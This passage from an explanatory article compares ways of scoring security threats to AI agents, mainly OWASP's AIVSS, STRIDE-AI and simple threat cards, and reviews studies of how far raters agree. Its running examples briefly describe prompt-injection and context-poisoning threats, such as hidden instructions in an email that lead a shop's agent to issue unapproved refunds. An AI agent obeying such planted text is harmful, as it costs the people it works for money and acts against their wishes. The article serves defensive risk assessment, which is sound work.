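| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a database |
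| Language | Takes only structured input | Uses plain language to find and answer things, not to act | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
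| Persistence | No memory | Remembers one session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | A few limited switches | Takes on different roles freely |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

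Version 0.5 has nearly the same list, but with "goal-driven planning" (making and carrying out multi-step plans) instead of language. OWASP chose a three-point scale to make ratings easier to repeat. All ten factors have equal weight, so an agent's memory counts as much as its freedom to act without approval.

### Averaging in version 0.5

The version 0.5 formula is

AIVSS = (CVSS + factor total) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier.

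The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if somebody has shown a working attack, and about 0.91 if neither is true. OWASP says it deliberately weights the flaw and the agent equally.

*Beyond the Mandate*, published in August 2026, still uses this version to score its 48 threats to Google's payment protocol. One of them is the poisoning of a shopping agent's context, meaning that someone plants misleading material for the agent to read before the user authorises a purchase. It has a CVSS score of 8.3. The researchers rate five factors at 0.5 and four at 1, and give self-modification 0, for a total of 6.5. The score is therefore

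(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2,

which is High. Eight of the 48 threats reach that band in at least one of the five architectures. The researchers also include a mitigation factor in their formula, but set it to 1 because they want to rank the threats before any defences are in place.

Another of their threats is replay, in which someone reuses a valid payment authorisation. With one agent, the CVSS score is 8.9 and the factor total is 4.0, so the result is 6.3. If the buyer's side consists of several agents, they can all use the same authorisation at once. This raises the multi-agent factor from 0 to 1 and the result to 6.7. The threat is still rated Medium, although an attacker might now collect several payments in the time it took to collect one. The increase would be the same for any flaw, because a full point on any factor adds 0.485 to the result at the default multiplier.

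Averaging has a worse effect on severe flaws that have little to do with agents. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and no agent factors gets

(10.0 + 0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 4.9,

which is only Medium. It would need a factor total of at least 4.5 to reach High.

One of OWASP's examples comes close to this extreme. A hostile state slips code into a popular software library, and the code takes over any computer that starts an agent built with it. The CVSS score is 9.3, but the factor total is 1.0 because the agent is merely the victim, so the AIVSS score is 5.0. OWASP argues that this correctly moderates the CVSS score, which is hard to accept because the owner has lost the whole computer either way. OWASP adds that the factor total could rise as high as 10 if attackers began to exploit agents' behaviour in such attacks.

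### Amplification in version 0.8

OWASP replaced the average with what it calls an amplification model. Its example is a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database, with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a program that only produces reports. It is much worse in an agent that can read the database, work out what the contents mean and email them to a competitor. The formula therefore starts from the CVSS score and closes part of the gap between it and 10:

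uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

For the poisoned shopping agent, the gap is 1.7, so the uplift is 1.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 1.07, which brings the score to 9.4. Here are the earlier cases under both formulas, with the same factor totals and no mitigation. The version 0.8 totals are approximate because of the change from planning to language.

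| Case | CVSS | Factor total | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned context | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 High | 9.4 Critical |
| Replay, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 Medium | 9.3 Critical |
| Replay, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 Medium | 9.4 Critical |
| Severe flaw, no agent factors | 10.0 | 0 | 4.9 Medium | 10.0 Critical |

The last row is now sensible, but the replay rows are less so, because moving from one agent to several adds only 0.1. A severe flaw already scores so close to 10 that the agent's ratings hardly affect the score.

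Minor flaws have the opposite problem, because the uplift raises their scores too much. With a factor total of 6.5 and the default multiplier, it closes 63% of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so even the most trivial flaw gets at least 6.3. Flaws with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more become High, and those with 7.2 or more become Critical. A company that promises to fix every Critical flaw within a week, for example, could find that most flaws in its agents now qualify. OWASP uses the same band limits as CVSS but warns that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

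The threat multiplier now affects only the uplift. It is still 1 for a flaw under attack and 0.97 for a demonstrated one, but it drops to 0.5 if nobody has reported a way to exploit it. OWASP sets the first two values close together because an attack on an agent is often just text that anyone can copy, and because attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

The mitigation factor is much more powerful:

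| Existing defences | Mitigation factor | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| None or weak (the default) | 1.00 | 10.0 Critical |
| Partial | 0.83 | 8.3 High |
| Strong | 0.67 | 6.7 Medium |

If a rater judges the defences strong, every threat therefore scores Medium or lower, whatever the other answers. OWASP counts defences as strong only if they are effective, validated and consistently enforced under real conditions. It also says the value of 0.67 is provisional, and that the project's members agreed on it and intend to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. Until then, this one answer can outweigh the ten factor ratings, although there is little evidence for its value.

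### The same ten risks in both versions

OWASP works through an example of each of ten risks to agents. Most of the scenarios are close to those in version 0.5, and the only CVSS score that changed is for the risk to orchestration, where one agent directs others. OWASP calculates all these scores with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and assumes no mitigation.

| Risk | CVSS | Factor total, 0.5 | Score, 0.5 | Factor total, 0.8 | Score, 0.8 |
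|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of tools | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Exploited orchestration | 8.3, later 9.4 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Unsafe control of critical systems | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
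| Supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

In version 0.5, four risks are High, five Medium and one Low. In version 0.8, seven are Critical and three High. A team that relied on the bands would learn less from version 0.8 than from CVSS alone, which spreads the same ten risks over all four bands.

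The order hardly differs from the CVSS order either. Cascading failures overtake identity impersonation, one tie disappears and another appears, and everything else stays in place. Amplification can in principle reshuffle a ranking significantly, as OWASP says, but only if factor totals or multipliers differ between threats. If a team rates its agent once and uses the same total and multipliers for every threat, the AIVSS order is the same as the CVSS order, apart from ties caused by rounding. The same is true of the old averaging formula.

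It therefore matters a good deal whether raters should rate the agent or the threat. Most of the definitions describe the agent, such as whether it has a memory, but OWASP's examples often rate the threat. The supply-chain example gets 0 for language because the attack is in the code, although the agent might well take instructions in plain language. In the impersonation example, the ratings describe the attacker's agent, which fakes a person's face and voice to extort a chief executive. A team defending against such calls could hardly know how much memory that agent has.

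The factor totals also rose for all ten risks, in part because the project changed its judgements. In the supply-chain example, the attack and the CVSS score are unchanged, but the scores for opacity, non-determinism, identity and multi-agent interaction rose from 0 to 1. This barely affects the result, because the new formula would give 9.4 even with the old total of 1.0. The increase matters much more for goal manipulation, where the old total of 4.0 would give 5.2 (Medium) instead of 7.1 (High).

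In that example, an attacker gradually changes what a long-running assistant is trying to do. OWASP gives the agent a full point for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". Under the written definitions, a full point is for an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. The definition for 0.5, changing its own prompts or settings, seems closer. With 0.5, the score would be 6.7 and the threat would be Medium.

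*Beyond the Mandate* has stricter rules for two of the factors. It gives points for non-determinism only if a language model's choice helps the attack succeed, and for self-modification only if the agent can change its own code, prompt, settings or policy while running. Rules like these leave less room for disagreement, and any team that uses AIVSS would do well to write its own before scoring.

Raters may also count the same fact more than once. CVSS already includes damage to other systems, and OWASP tells raters to consider everything the agent can reach through its tools and its contact with other agents. Raters then score tools and multi-agent interaction as separate factors. In the tool misuse example, the agent's links to internal development systems raise both the CVSS score and the factor total. The double counting adds little there because the CVSS score is already 9.4, but it would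 add more to a threat in the middle of the scale.

### OWASP's caveat and its survey of contributors

OWASP acknowledges that AIVSS scores are ordinal. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP draws two rules from this:

- Teams should not average the scores of several findings.
- Teams should treat scores in the same band as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 are both just Critical. A difference that crosses a boundary, such as 6.8 and 7.2, still matters.

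The caveat is welcome, but seven of the ten example risks fall in the top band, and a team that follows the second rule has no way to choose among them. If the team ignores the rule and sorts by decimals, it relies on differences that OWASP says have no practical meaning. OWASP is also working on an SSVC-style decision tree to use alongside the scores, which might help a team sort Critical threats by the action each one needs.

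In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to the project to rank the ten risks by severity. The results differ noticeably from the scores:

| Risk | Contributors' view | Place by version 0.8 score |
|---|---|---|
| Access control violation | Highest | Joint 3rd |
| Unsafe control of critical systems | Close behind | 7th |
| Goal manipulation | Close behind | 10th |
| Orchestration, tool misuse, memory manipulation | Upper middle | 1st, 2nd and 8th |
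| Supply chain, identity impersonation | Middle | Joint 3rd and 6th |
| Untraceability, cascading failures | Lower | 9th and 5th |

Contributors ranked goal manipulation near the top, but it has the lowest score. The difference may come from the scored example, in which an assistant with no tools gives inaccurate answers. Contributors were probably imagining an agent that controls money or machinery, since OWASP says they worried about irreversible effects in the real world. A score for one scenario therefore doesn't reliably show how serious a whole category of risk is.

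The contributors' highest and lowest average ratings were only 31% of the full range apart. OWASP takes this as a sign that the ten risks are tightly connected, and as support for a weighted formula with several factors. Disagreement among the contributors could also produce close averages, since a risk that half of them ranked first and half ranked last would end up in the middle. The ten factors all have the same weight in any case. OWASP calls the survey an outside check on the framework, but the respondents had helped to make the framework, so their answers are weak evidence that the scores are right.

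The version 0.5 scores are no better as evidence, because OWASP adjusted their factor totals to match a ranking it had already chosen. The scores were therefore almost guaranteed to agree with the ranking.

### Scoring threat D

The CVSS values suggested earlier for threat D, the hidden refund instructions, give a base score of 6.3. The factor ratings below are illustrative and describe the shop's agent:

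| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It can refund $200 without asking anyone |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can pay out money, but only up to the limit |
| Language | 1 | Text in an email can lead directly to a refund |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses the email, the order and a few help passages |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | Its choices vary, but ordinary code caps each refund |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The shop records refunds but not why the model chose them |
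| Persistence | 0.5 | It keeps text only while it deals with one email |
| Identity | 0 | It always uses the same account |
| Multi-agent | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its own set-up |
| **Total** | **4.5** | |

With the default multiplier and no mitigation, the version 0.8 score is

6.3 + (3.7 × 0.45 × 0.97) = 7.9,

which is High. The staff needn't argue for long about the factors, because any total from 2 to 7 would put threat D in the same band.

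They should argue about mitigation instead. The $200 limit is a partial defence, since an attacker can send a second email. If the staff call it partial mitigation, the score falls to 7.9 × 0.83 = 6.6, and threat D becomes Medium. But the limit has already lowered the ratings for tools and non-determinism, and it is one reason for choosing a low loss of integrity in CVSS. Counting it again here would credit the shop four times for the same line of code, so the default multiplier of 1 seems fairer.

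AIVSS doesn't help the shop decide between threat D and threat B, in which one customer sees another's order. The two threats could have the same CVSS score, as the earlier ratings showed. They also involve the same agent, so a team that rates the agent once will give B a 7.9 as well. The staff could separate the two threats by rating the factors for each one, but, like CVSS, the score would still leave out the customers affected and the money lost.

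Scoring each threat takes 23 answers: 11 for CVSS, ten for the agent and one each for known attacks and mitigation. OWASP describes seven groups of staff who might contribute, from developers to the chief security officer, and advises reassessing the system whenever its tools, models or connections change significantly. A bank may be able to do that, but at the shop the same two or three people would have to fill in every column.

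### Two ratings in STRIDE-AI

The worksheet in the 2026 *STRIDE-AI* is much shorter. It is an ordinary likelihood-impact grid, with both scales adapted to AI:

| | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | The attack takes significant resources, and no public tools exist, as with poisoning a model's weights | Automated tools exist and the attacker needs hardly any expertise, as with direct prompt injection |
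| **Impact** | Slightly worse output | A catastrophe, such as a leak of personal data or the loss of all safety restrictions |

Scores of 20 or more are Critical, 12 to 19 High, 6 to 11 Medium and 5 or less Low. The researchers rated prompt injection against their test chatbot 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a score of 20. After adding their defences, they lowered likelihood to 2 and the score fell to 10, which is Medium. Under one caption in the paper, only scores above 20 are Critical, which would have made the original threat High.

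Lowering the likelihood rating is reasonable, since far fewer attacks succeeded after the fix, but the change doesn't follow from the scale. The scale bases likelihood on the tools and expertise an attacker needs, and the researchers ran the same prompts before and after the fix. They must have used the success rate to choose the new rating, but the paper has no rule for converting a success rate into a number from 1 to 5. Another rater might have chosen 3, which would have left the threat rated High, with a score of 15.

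For threat D, the shop's staff could copy the chatbot's likelihood of 4. If they rate the impact of a series of false refunds as 3, the score is 12, which just reaches High. If they think a loss of a few hundred dollars deserves a 2, the score is 8, which is Medium. The impact scale is based on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it is of little use for rating a financial loss.

Threat B, a leak of personal data, fits even less well. Leaking personal data suggests a 5 for impact, even though only one customer is affected. But the leak can happen by accident, with no tools or expertise, so one rater might give it a likelihood of 5 and get 25, the highest possible score. Another who thought such mix-ups were rare might choose 1 and get 5, which is Low. Like the OWASP Risk Rating, the likelihood scale suits attacks better than accidents.

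*STRIDE-AI* acknowledges that its scoring relies heavily on the analyst's judgement and that different raters could produce different results. Its researchers plan a study with several assessors.

### A card without a score

A team can also do without a formula and write a short card for each threat. The card names the part of the system at risk and the closest category on an OWASP list, then leaves the priority to the people who read it. The shop's card for threat D might look like this:

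| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Agent program |
| OWASP category | Prompt injection |
| What could happen | Hidden text in an email leads to a refund nobody approved |
| Who loses | The shop, up to $200 each time |
| Priority and reason | High: anyone can try it, and a trick that works can be repeated |

The three designs differ mainly in where the rater has to use judgement:

| Design | What the rater enters | Result | What remains a matter of judgement |
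|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS version 0.8 | 23 answers | A score from 0 to 10 and a band | Whether to rate the agent or the threat; how strong the defences are; the order within a band |
| *STRIDE-AI* | Two ratings | A score from 1 to 25 and a band | The middle of both scales; how to rate accidents; how much a fix should lower the score |
| Threat card | A component, a category and a few sentences | A described threat with a stated priority | The whole ranking |

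The card takes a few minutes to write, and a manager can understand why it has its priority without learning a formula. The component also shows who on the staff should look for a fix. The OWASP category is less useful, and the staff would have to leave that line blank for threat A. The shop's staff can lay five cards on a table and argue about the order, but they would probably have to sort forty into bands first, which would require an agreed definition of High.

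## Checking whether different raters agree

Suppose the shop's owner asks two employees to fill in the same worksheet separately. If one puts threat D first and the other puts threat B first, the owner doesn't know which to fix first. Researchers have several ways to measure how well raters agree, and these can give very different results for the same ratings.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of items that two raters score the same. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, had two assessors score 15 security controls, such as limits on how often someone can call a service, in each of two open-source AI projects. Scores ran from 0 to 3, with 3 for the strongest control. The assessors gave the same score to 18 of the 30 items (60%) and differed by at most one point on 29 (96.7%).

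Some of those matches could be luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

One assessor gave 13 zeros, 7 ones, 9 twos and 1 three. The other gave 12 zeros, 7 ones, 9 twos and 2 threes. If both had assigned these scores at random, the probability that they both gave an item zero would have been 13/30 × 12/30. Adding the equivalent probabilities for ones, twos and threes gives a chance agreement of 0.32. The observed agreement was 0.60, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

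Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same as one between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa counts scores that are close as partial agreement. Linear weights make the penalty proportional to the gap between scores, and quadratic weights make it proportional to the square of the gap, so a one-level gap is penalised a ninth as much as a three-level gap. For the same 30 pairs of scores, kappa is 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. A widely used scale labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so the choice of weights can change the label given to the same scores.

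Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is that between pairs of ratings drawn at random from everyone's pooled ratings. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits studies where each person rates only part of a list.

Gwet's AC2 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. As more ratings fall into one band, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises and Gwet's falls. This matters a lot for threat worksheets, where raters often put most threats in the same band.

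Suppose two raters sort 20 threats into Medium and High. They disagree about two threats, and each rater calls one of those two High. The table compares a list that divides evenly between the bands with one that is nearly all Medium:

| | Even list | Lopsided list |
|---|---|---|
| Both say Medium | 9 | 18 |
| Both say High | 9 | 0 |
| They disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Exact agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
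| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's coefficient, no weights | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights, four bands | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On the lopsided list, each rater called 19 of the 20 threats Medium. Two people who assigned ratings at random in those proportions would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than these two did, so kappa is negative. Gwet's estimate of chance agreement for two bands is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or only 9.5%.

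Both answers are valid, but they suit different purposes. On the lopsided list, each rater rated one threat High, and they chose different threats. The 18 threats that both raters called Medium don't help a team decide what to fix first, so kappa and alpha are more useful for that purpose. A team that only wants to know whether a threat one person rates Medium would usually get the same rating from someone else could use exact agreement or Gwet's coefficient.

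With quadratic weights, AC2 penalises small disagreements very lightly. Suppose two raters disagreed about every threat on the even list, with one saying Medium wherever the other said High. Kappa would be −1, the worst possible value. AC2, calculated over the four bands from Low to Critical, would still be 0.79.

### People scoring ordinary software flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each participant scored four of eight real flaws with version 3.1. The researchers chose the flaws based on which questions and common kinds of flaw experienced users said led to arguments, so agreement on a random set might be better.

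The survey's published data, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, include the number of participants whose answers put each flaw in each severity band. The last column below, calculated from those counts, shows how often two participants picked at random would put the flaw in the same band.

| Flaw | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Same band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A login cookie lacks a standard protection | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |
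| An uploaded image can carry hostile code | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| A link to a website can carry hostile code | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
| A banking app doesn't check which server it is talking to | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
| An administrator can send unauthorised commands to a database | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| A hostile PDF can take over the Chrome browser | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
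| A hostile PDF can take over Adobe Acrobat | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
| A web server reveals its version number | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |

The average is 41%. A company that asked two such people to score one of these flaws would usually get two different bands.

Much of the disagreement came from a question called Scope, about whether a flaw in one component could harm others outside its security boundary. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on it for all five flaws where Wunder and colleagues examined the answers. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to tossing a coin ten times. For the database flaw, 34 of 97 participants chose "changed". If a rater gives the most popular answer to each of the other seven questions, choosing "changed" instead of "unchanged" raises that flaw's score from 7.2 (High) to 9.1 (Critical).

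Participants also imagined different scenarios when rating the harm a flaw could do. Of the 196, 121 said they usually considered a realistic case, while 65 considered a reasonable worst case, which is what the official guidance requires. The same difference could easily arise with any worksheet that has an impact column, including the shop's. One employee might rate threat D assuming a single $200 refund, and the other assuming a weekend of them.

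A few participants seem to have worked backwards from the score they wanted. One admitted to choosing an attack vector arbitrarily to force the score down to Low. When people can see the score as they answer, they can adjust their answers until it matches their first impression. Agreement between scores may then reflect shared impressions more than the questions on the form.

Version 4.0 replaces the Scope question with three questions about losses in other systems, which should remove one source of confusion. But it keeps the questions about where the attacker must be and what a victim must do, and participants disagreed about those too. For the hostile image file, 57 thought a victim had to do something and 40 did not, because they disagreed about whether visiting the page counts. Version 4.0 splits "a victim must do something" into "passive" and "active", which may help, but the percentages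 above shouldn't be taken as results for the new version.

#### The same person nine months later

Wunder and colleagues also asked participants to score two of their flaws again after nine months, and 59 did so. Of these, 68% put at least one of the two in a different severity band. This figure measures how often people disagreed with their own earlier answers, though people often cite such figures as disagreement between raters.

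The rate for single flaws is lower, with between 34% and 56% of participants changing their band, depending on the flaw. Overall, 67 of the 118 repeat ratings (57%) stayed the same. For those four flaws, two different participants in the main survey would have matched about 42% of the time. Participants therefore agreed with their own earlier ratings only somewhat more often than with other people's. This suggests that many of them had no settled opinion, so a company can't get consistent scores by giving all the work to one person.

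#### Experience and training

Years of using CVSS made no detectable difference to how many answers participants got right. Those who used the official documents while scoring did better, but only about a quarter said they did, and roughly 30% had never read them. All the personal factors together explained about 12% of the variation in correctness. *Consistency of CVSS*, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg's summary of the study, attributes the inconsistency more to the questions and documents than to the people.

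*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who had specialised in security and 19 security professionals. Everyone attended the same introduction to CVSS version 3 and then had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from short descriptions. The study measured accuracy by counting departures from the official CVSS group's scores. It did not measure agreement between participants, but the two are connected, because people who often depart from the same reference in different ways can't agree often.

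Security knowledge cut the odds of a mistake by roughly 30% to 60% on most questions. The professionals clearly did better than the security students on only one question, whether a victim has to do something for the attack to work. They got it wrong 28% of the time, compared with 45% for both groups of students.

Because that question has two possible answers, two professionals who were each wrong 28% of the time, independently, would agree in 0.72² + 0.28² = 60% of cases. Real agreement was probably higher, since both would make the same mistake when a flaw was badly described. Still, hiring experts doesn't guarantee consistent ratings, at least when they are new to the form and have three minutes per flaw.

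### People rating threats to AI

The lowest agreement comes from a 2024 experiment with a tool that helps developers think of harms their AI features could cause. The developers listed 895 distinct possible harms for four features, including an email summariser and a maths tutor. Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the harms, with three raters for each, using a four-point scale for how far they agreed that the harm was likely and that it would be severe. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For severity, pairs ranged from −0.23 to 0.31. Agreement was this low even with quadratic weights, which count close ratings as partial agreement.

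One entry for the email summariser listed the company and its product team as the victims and described the harm only as "Prompt injection attack". Its likelihood ratings were 3, 1 and 3, and its severity ratings were 2, 1 and 3. The raters could read details of the summariser, including its prompt, but the entry omitted the attacker's goal and the resulting damage, so each rater had to imagine them. The researchers thought the disagreement came from the raters' different backgrounds and doubted that more or better raters would remove it. That may be true of harms such as stereotyping, where people's values differ, but for prompt injection a fuller description seems more promising. Kappa may also understate agreement here, because many of the published ratings are 3s.

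The assessors in Huang and colleagues' test agreed much more closely. They worked from written definitions of each score and a list of files to check, and they rated defences that either existed or didn't. They disagreed mostly about practices that a project's documents described but no file showed anyone enforcing. For example, one assessor gave a project 0 for vulnerability scanning and the other gave it 2. The researchers settled unclear cases by taking the lower score, a rule other raters could follow.

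Huang and colleagues argue that these differences are unlikely to dominate the final results because nearly all are only one level. But in 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. Their method gives an attack the highest feasibility rating if any essential defence against it scores 0, so a gap between 0 and 1 can matter more than a gap between 1 and 2. Applying the rules to each assessor's scores separately would show how much the disagreements change the ratings. Huang and colleagues also gave every attack the same impact rating in their experiments, so the test covers only the likelihood half of a likelihood-impact worksheet.

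#### Eight raters using AIVSS

*Beyond the Mandate* has the most direct test of a worksheet for AI agents. One researcher had scored the 48 threats to Google's payment protocol with version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages a CVSS score with a total for the agent. Eight other people, from universities and companies, then rated a sample of 25. All eight rated the same five threats, and two groups of four each rated a different batch of ten, for a total of 120 sets of ratings.

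For each threat, the raters answered the 11 CVSS questions and rated the ten agent factors. They didn't see a score or choose a band, so nobody could adjust their answers to reach a result they liked. The researchers calculated the scores and bands afterwards and got these results:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
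| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights | 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.98 |
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |

In addition, 111 of the 120 sets of ratings (92.5%) gave the same band as the original researcher's.

The researchers decided beforehand that the test would succeed if the lower end of the interval for AC2 was at least 0.61. They took this figure from the labels for kappa and acknowledge that nobody has validated it for AC2 with quadratic weights. The target was very easy to meet, since the two raters in the earlier example, who disagreed about every threat, would have passed with 0.79.

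Alpha is more informative than exact agreement. A value of 0.80 is good, but with only 25 threats, the interval runs from middling to almost perfect. Together, the two figures would also fit ratings where nearly all the threats fell into two neighbouring bands, with about three quarters in one of them. A rater who chose the more common band every time would then match a colleague about three quarters of the time without reading the threats. The eight raters clearly did better than that, but their 92.3% should be compared with a baseline like this rather than with zero.

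### Why the results differ so much

Two people using CVSS to score the same software flaw chose the same severity band about 41% of the time, and two people using AIVSS agreed 92% of the time. These figures don't show that AIVSS is more than twice as reliable, because CVSS supplies half of every AIVSS score in version 0.5 and several differences between the studies favour the AIVSS raters.

The people who rated threats to the payment system had more help. Each worked through two calibration examples before starting, and the questionnaire fixed how the system was set up for each threat. The instructions also specified which kind of harm each attacker's goal counted as. For instance, an unauthorised payment was a loss of integrity. Most participants in the CVSS survey had to rely on their own habits and a few sentences about a product they might never have used. The people who rated "Prompt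 injection attack" had details of the email summariser, but only those three words about the attack.

The averaging formula also hides disagreement. In version 0.5, changing one agent factor by half a point moves the score by about 0.24, while the Medium band is almost three points wide. The replay threat, in which someone reuses a payment authorisation, scores 6.3 with one agent. A second rater would have to raise three factors by half a point each to make it High. Opposite differences can also cancel out, so if one rater gives 1 for autonomy and 0.5 for tools and another gives the reverse, they get the same score.

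The answer to the Scope question in CVSS 3.1, by contrast, could change a score by almost two points. An average of many small ratings is steadier, but it also pulls the scores of different threats towards the middle.

Threats near a boundary still change bands easily. Poisoned context, in which someone plants misleading material for a shopping agent to read, scores 7.2. If one rater takes half a point off one factor, the score falls to 6.9 and the threat becomes Medium. The researchers deliberately included threats near the High boundary in their sample, so the 92.3% is more impressive than it would be for threats in the middle of a band.

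Raters might agree even more often on the bands in version 0.8 of AIVSS, but their agreement would be uninformative if nearly every threat lands in the top band, Critical. Poisoned context scores 9.4 in that version, and it would stay in Critical even if a rater lowered its factor total from 6.5 to 4.0.

A team running its own test can therefore learn more by comparing the raw ratings as well as the bands. Suppose the shop's two employees both rate threat D High, but one gives it 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact while the other gives it 3 and 5. Both multiply to 15, but the first employee expects more frequent and less severe losses than the second, and they would probably choose different fixes.

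### Language models as raters

An organisation with only two or three staff might use a language model as the second rater. It can fill in 40 rows in a minute and repeat the job as often as needed. Since its output varies between runs, the first thing to check is whether its ratings agree from one run to the next.

*Beyond the Mandate* includes a small test of this kind, but for finding threats rather than rating them. The researchers built a scanner that looks for their catalogued threats in a payment system, and tried it on 18 cases where a threat was present. One part of the scanner uses ordinary code. Two other parts use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One compares how different parties' software describes the same transaction, and the other attacks a test copy. The researchers ran each part alone five times.

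Across five runs, the ordinary code gave the same result every time. The two parts that use GPT-5.5 found a total of 12 threats, counting a threat twice if both parts found it. Eight of the 12 turned up in all five runs, and the other four turned up in two, three, three and four runs. If a threat has a 60% chance of turning up in any one run, a team has a 40% chance of missing it if they run the scanner once, and about a 6% chance if they run it three times (0.4³).

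Ratings leave more room for variation than yes-or-no findings, because a model can give any row a 3 in one run and a 4 in the next. A common response is to set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most probable token at each step. The researchers did this, and fixed the random seed, for the model that compared STRIDE-GPT's threats with their catalogue. These settings make results easier to reproduce, but they can also hide how much a rating varies. Suppose a model would rate threat B a 4 in 55% of runs and a 3 in the other 45%. At temperature 0 it would produce a 4 almost every time, and the rating would look much firmer than it is. Ten runs at the normal setting would show the shop that the row needs a human decision.

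Ten runs of the same model are not equivalent to ten raters, even if the results are identical, because every run comes from the same training. A model that underrates accidental leaks will probably underrate them each time. A better test would change things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the threats or the wording of their descriptions, and then compare the ratings with those of a different model and at least one person. The shop would also have to repeat the test whenever the provider replaced the model, since the new one might use the scale differently.

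### Agreement on bands and agreement on rank

A worksheet's main purpose is to put threats in order, and high agreement on bands doesn't show that raters agree on the order. Suppose the shop's two employees produce these scores:

| Threat | First employee | Second employee | Band for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Someone poses as a customer | 7.4 | 8.6 | High |
| B. One customer's records are shown to another | 8.1 | 7.8 | High |
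| C. A flood of long requests runs up cost | 5.2 | 5.6 | Medium |
| D. Instructions hidden in an email trigger a refund | 8.4 | 7.3 | High |
| E. False text is planted in the help documents | 7.9 | 8.2 | High |

The two employees agree on the band for every threat, so exact agreement is 100% and kappa, alpha and AC2 are all 1. But the first employee ranks the threats D, B, E, A, C, and the second ranks them A, E, B, D, C. If the shop has time to fix two threats this month, the first employee would choose D and B, and the second would choose A and E.

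Kendall's tau measures how closely two raters agree on the order of threats. It is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with the difference divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the orders are identical. Five threats make ten pairs. The employees agree on the four pairs that include C and disagree on the other six, so tau is (4 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.2.

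Two raters can also disagree on most bands but put the threats in exactly the same order, for example if one scores every threat two points higher than the other. A team that only needs to know what to fix first could use either rater's list. But the lists aren't interchangeable if the team has a rule such as "fix everything High within a month", because the stricter rater's scores would give it far more work.

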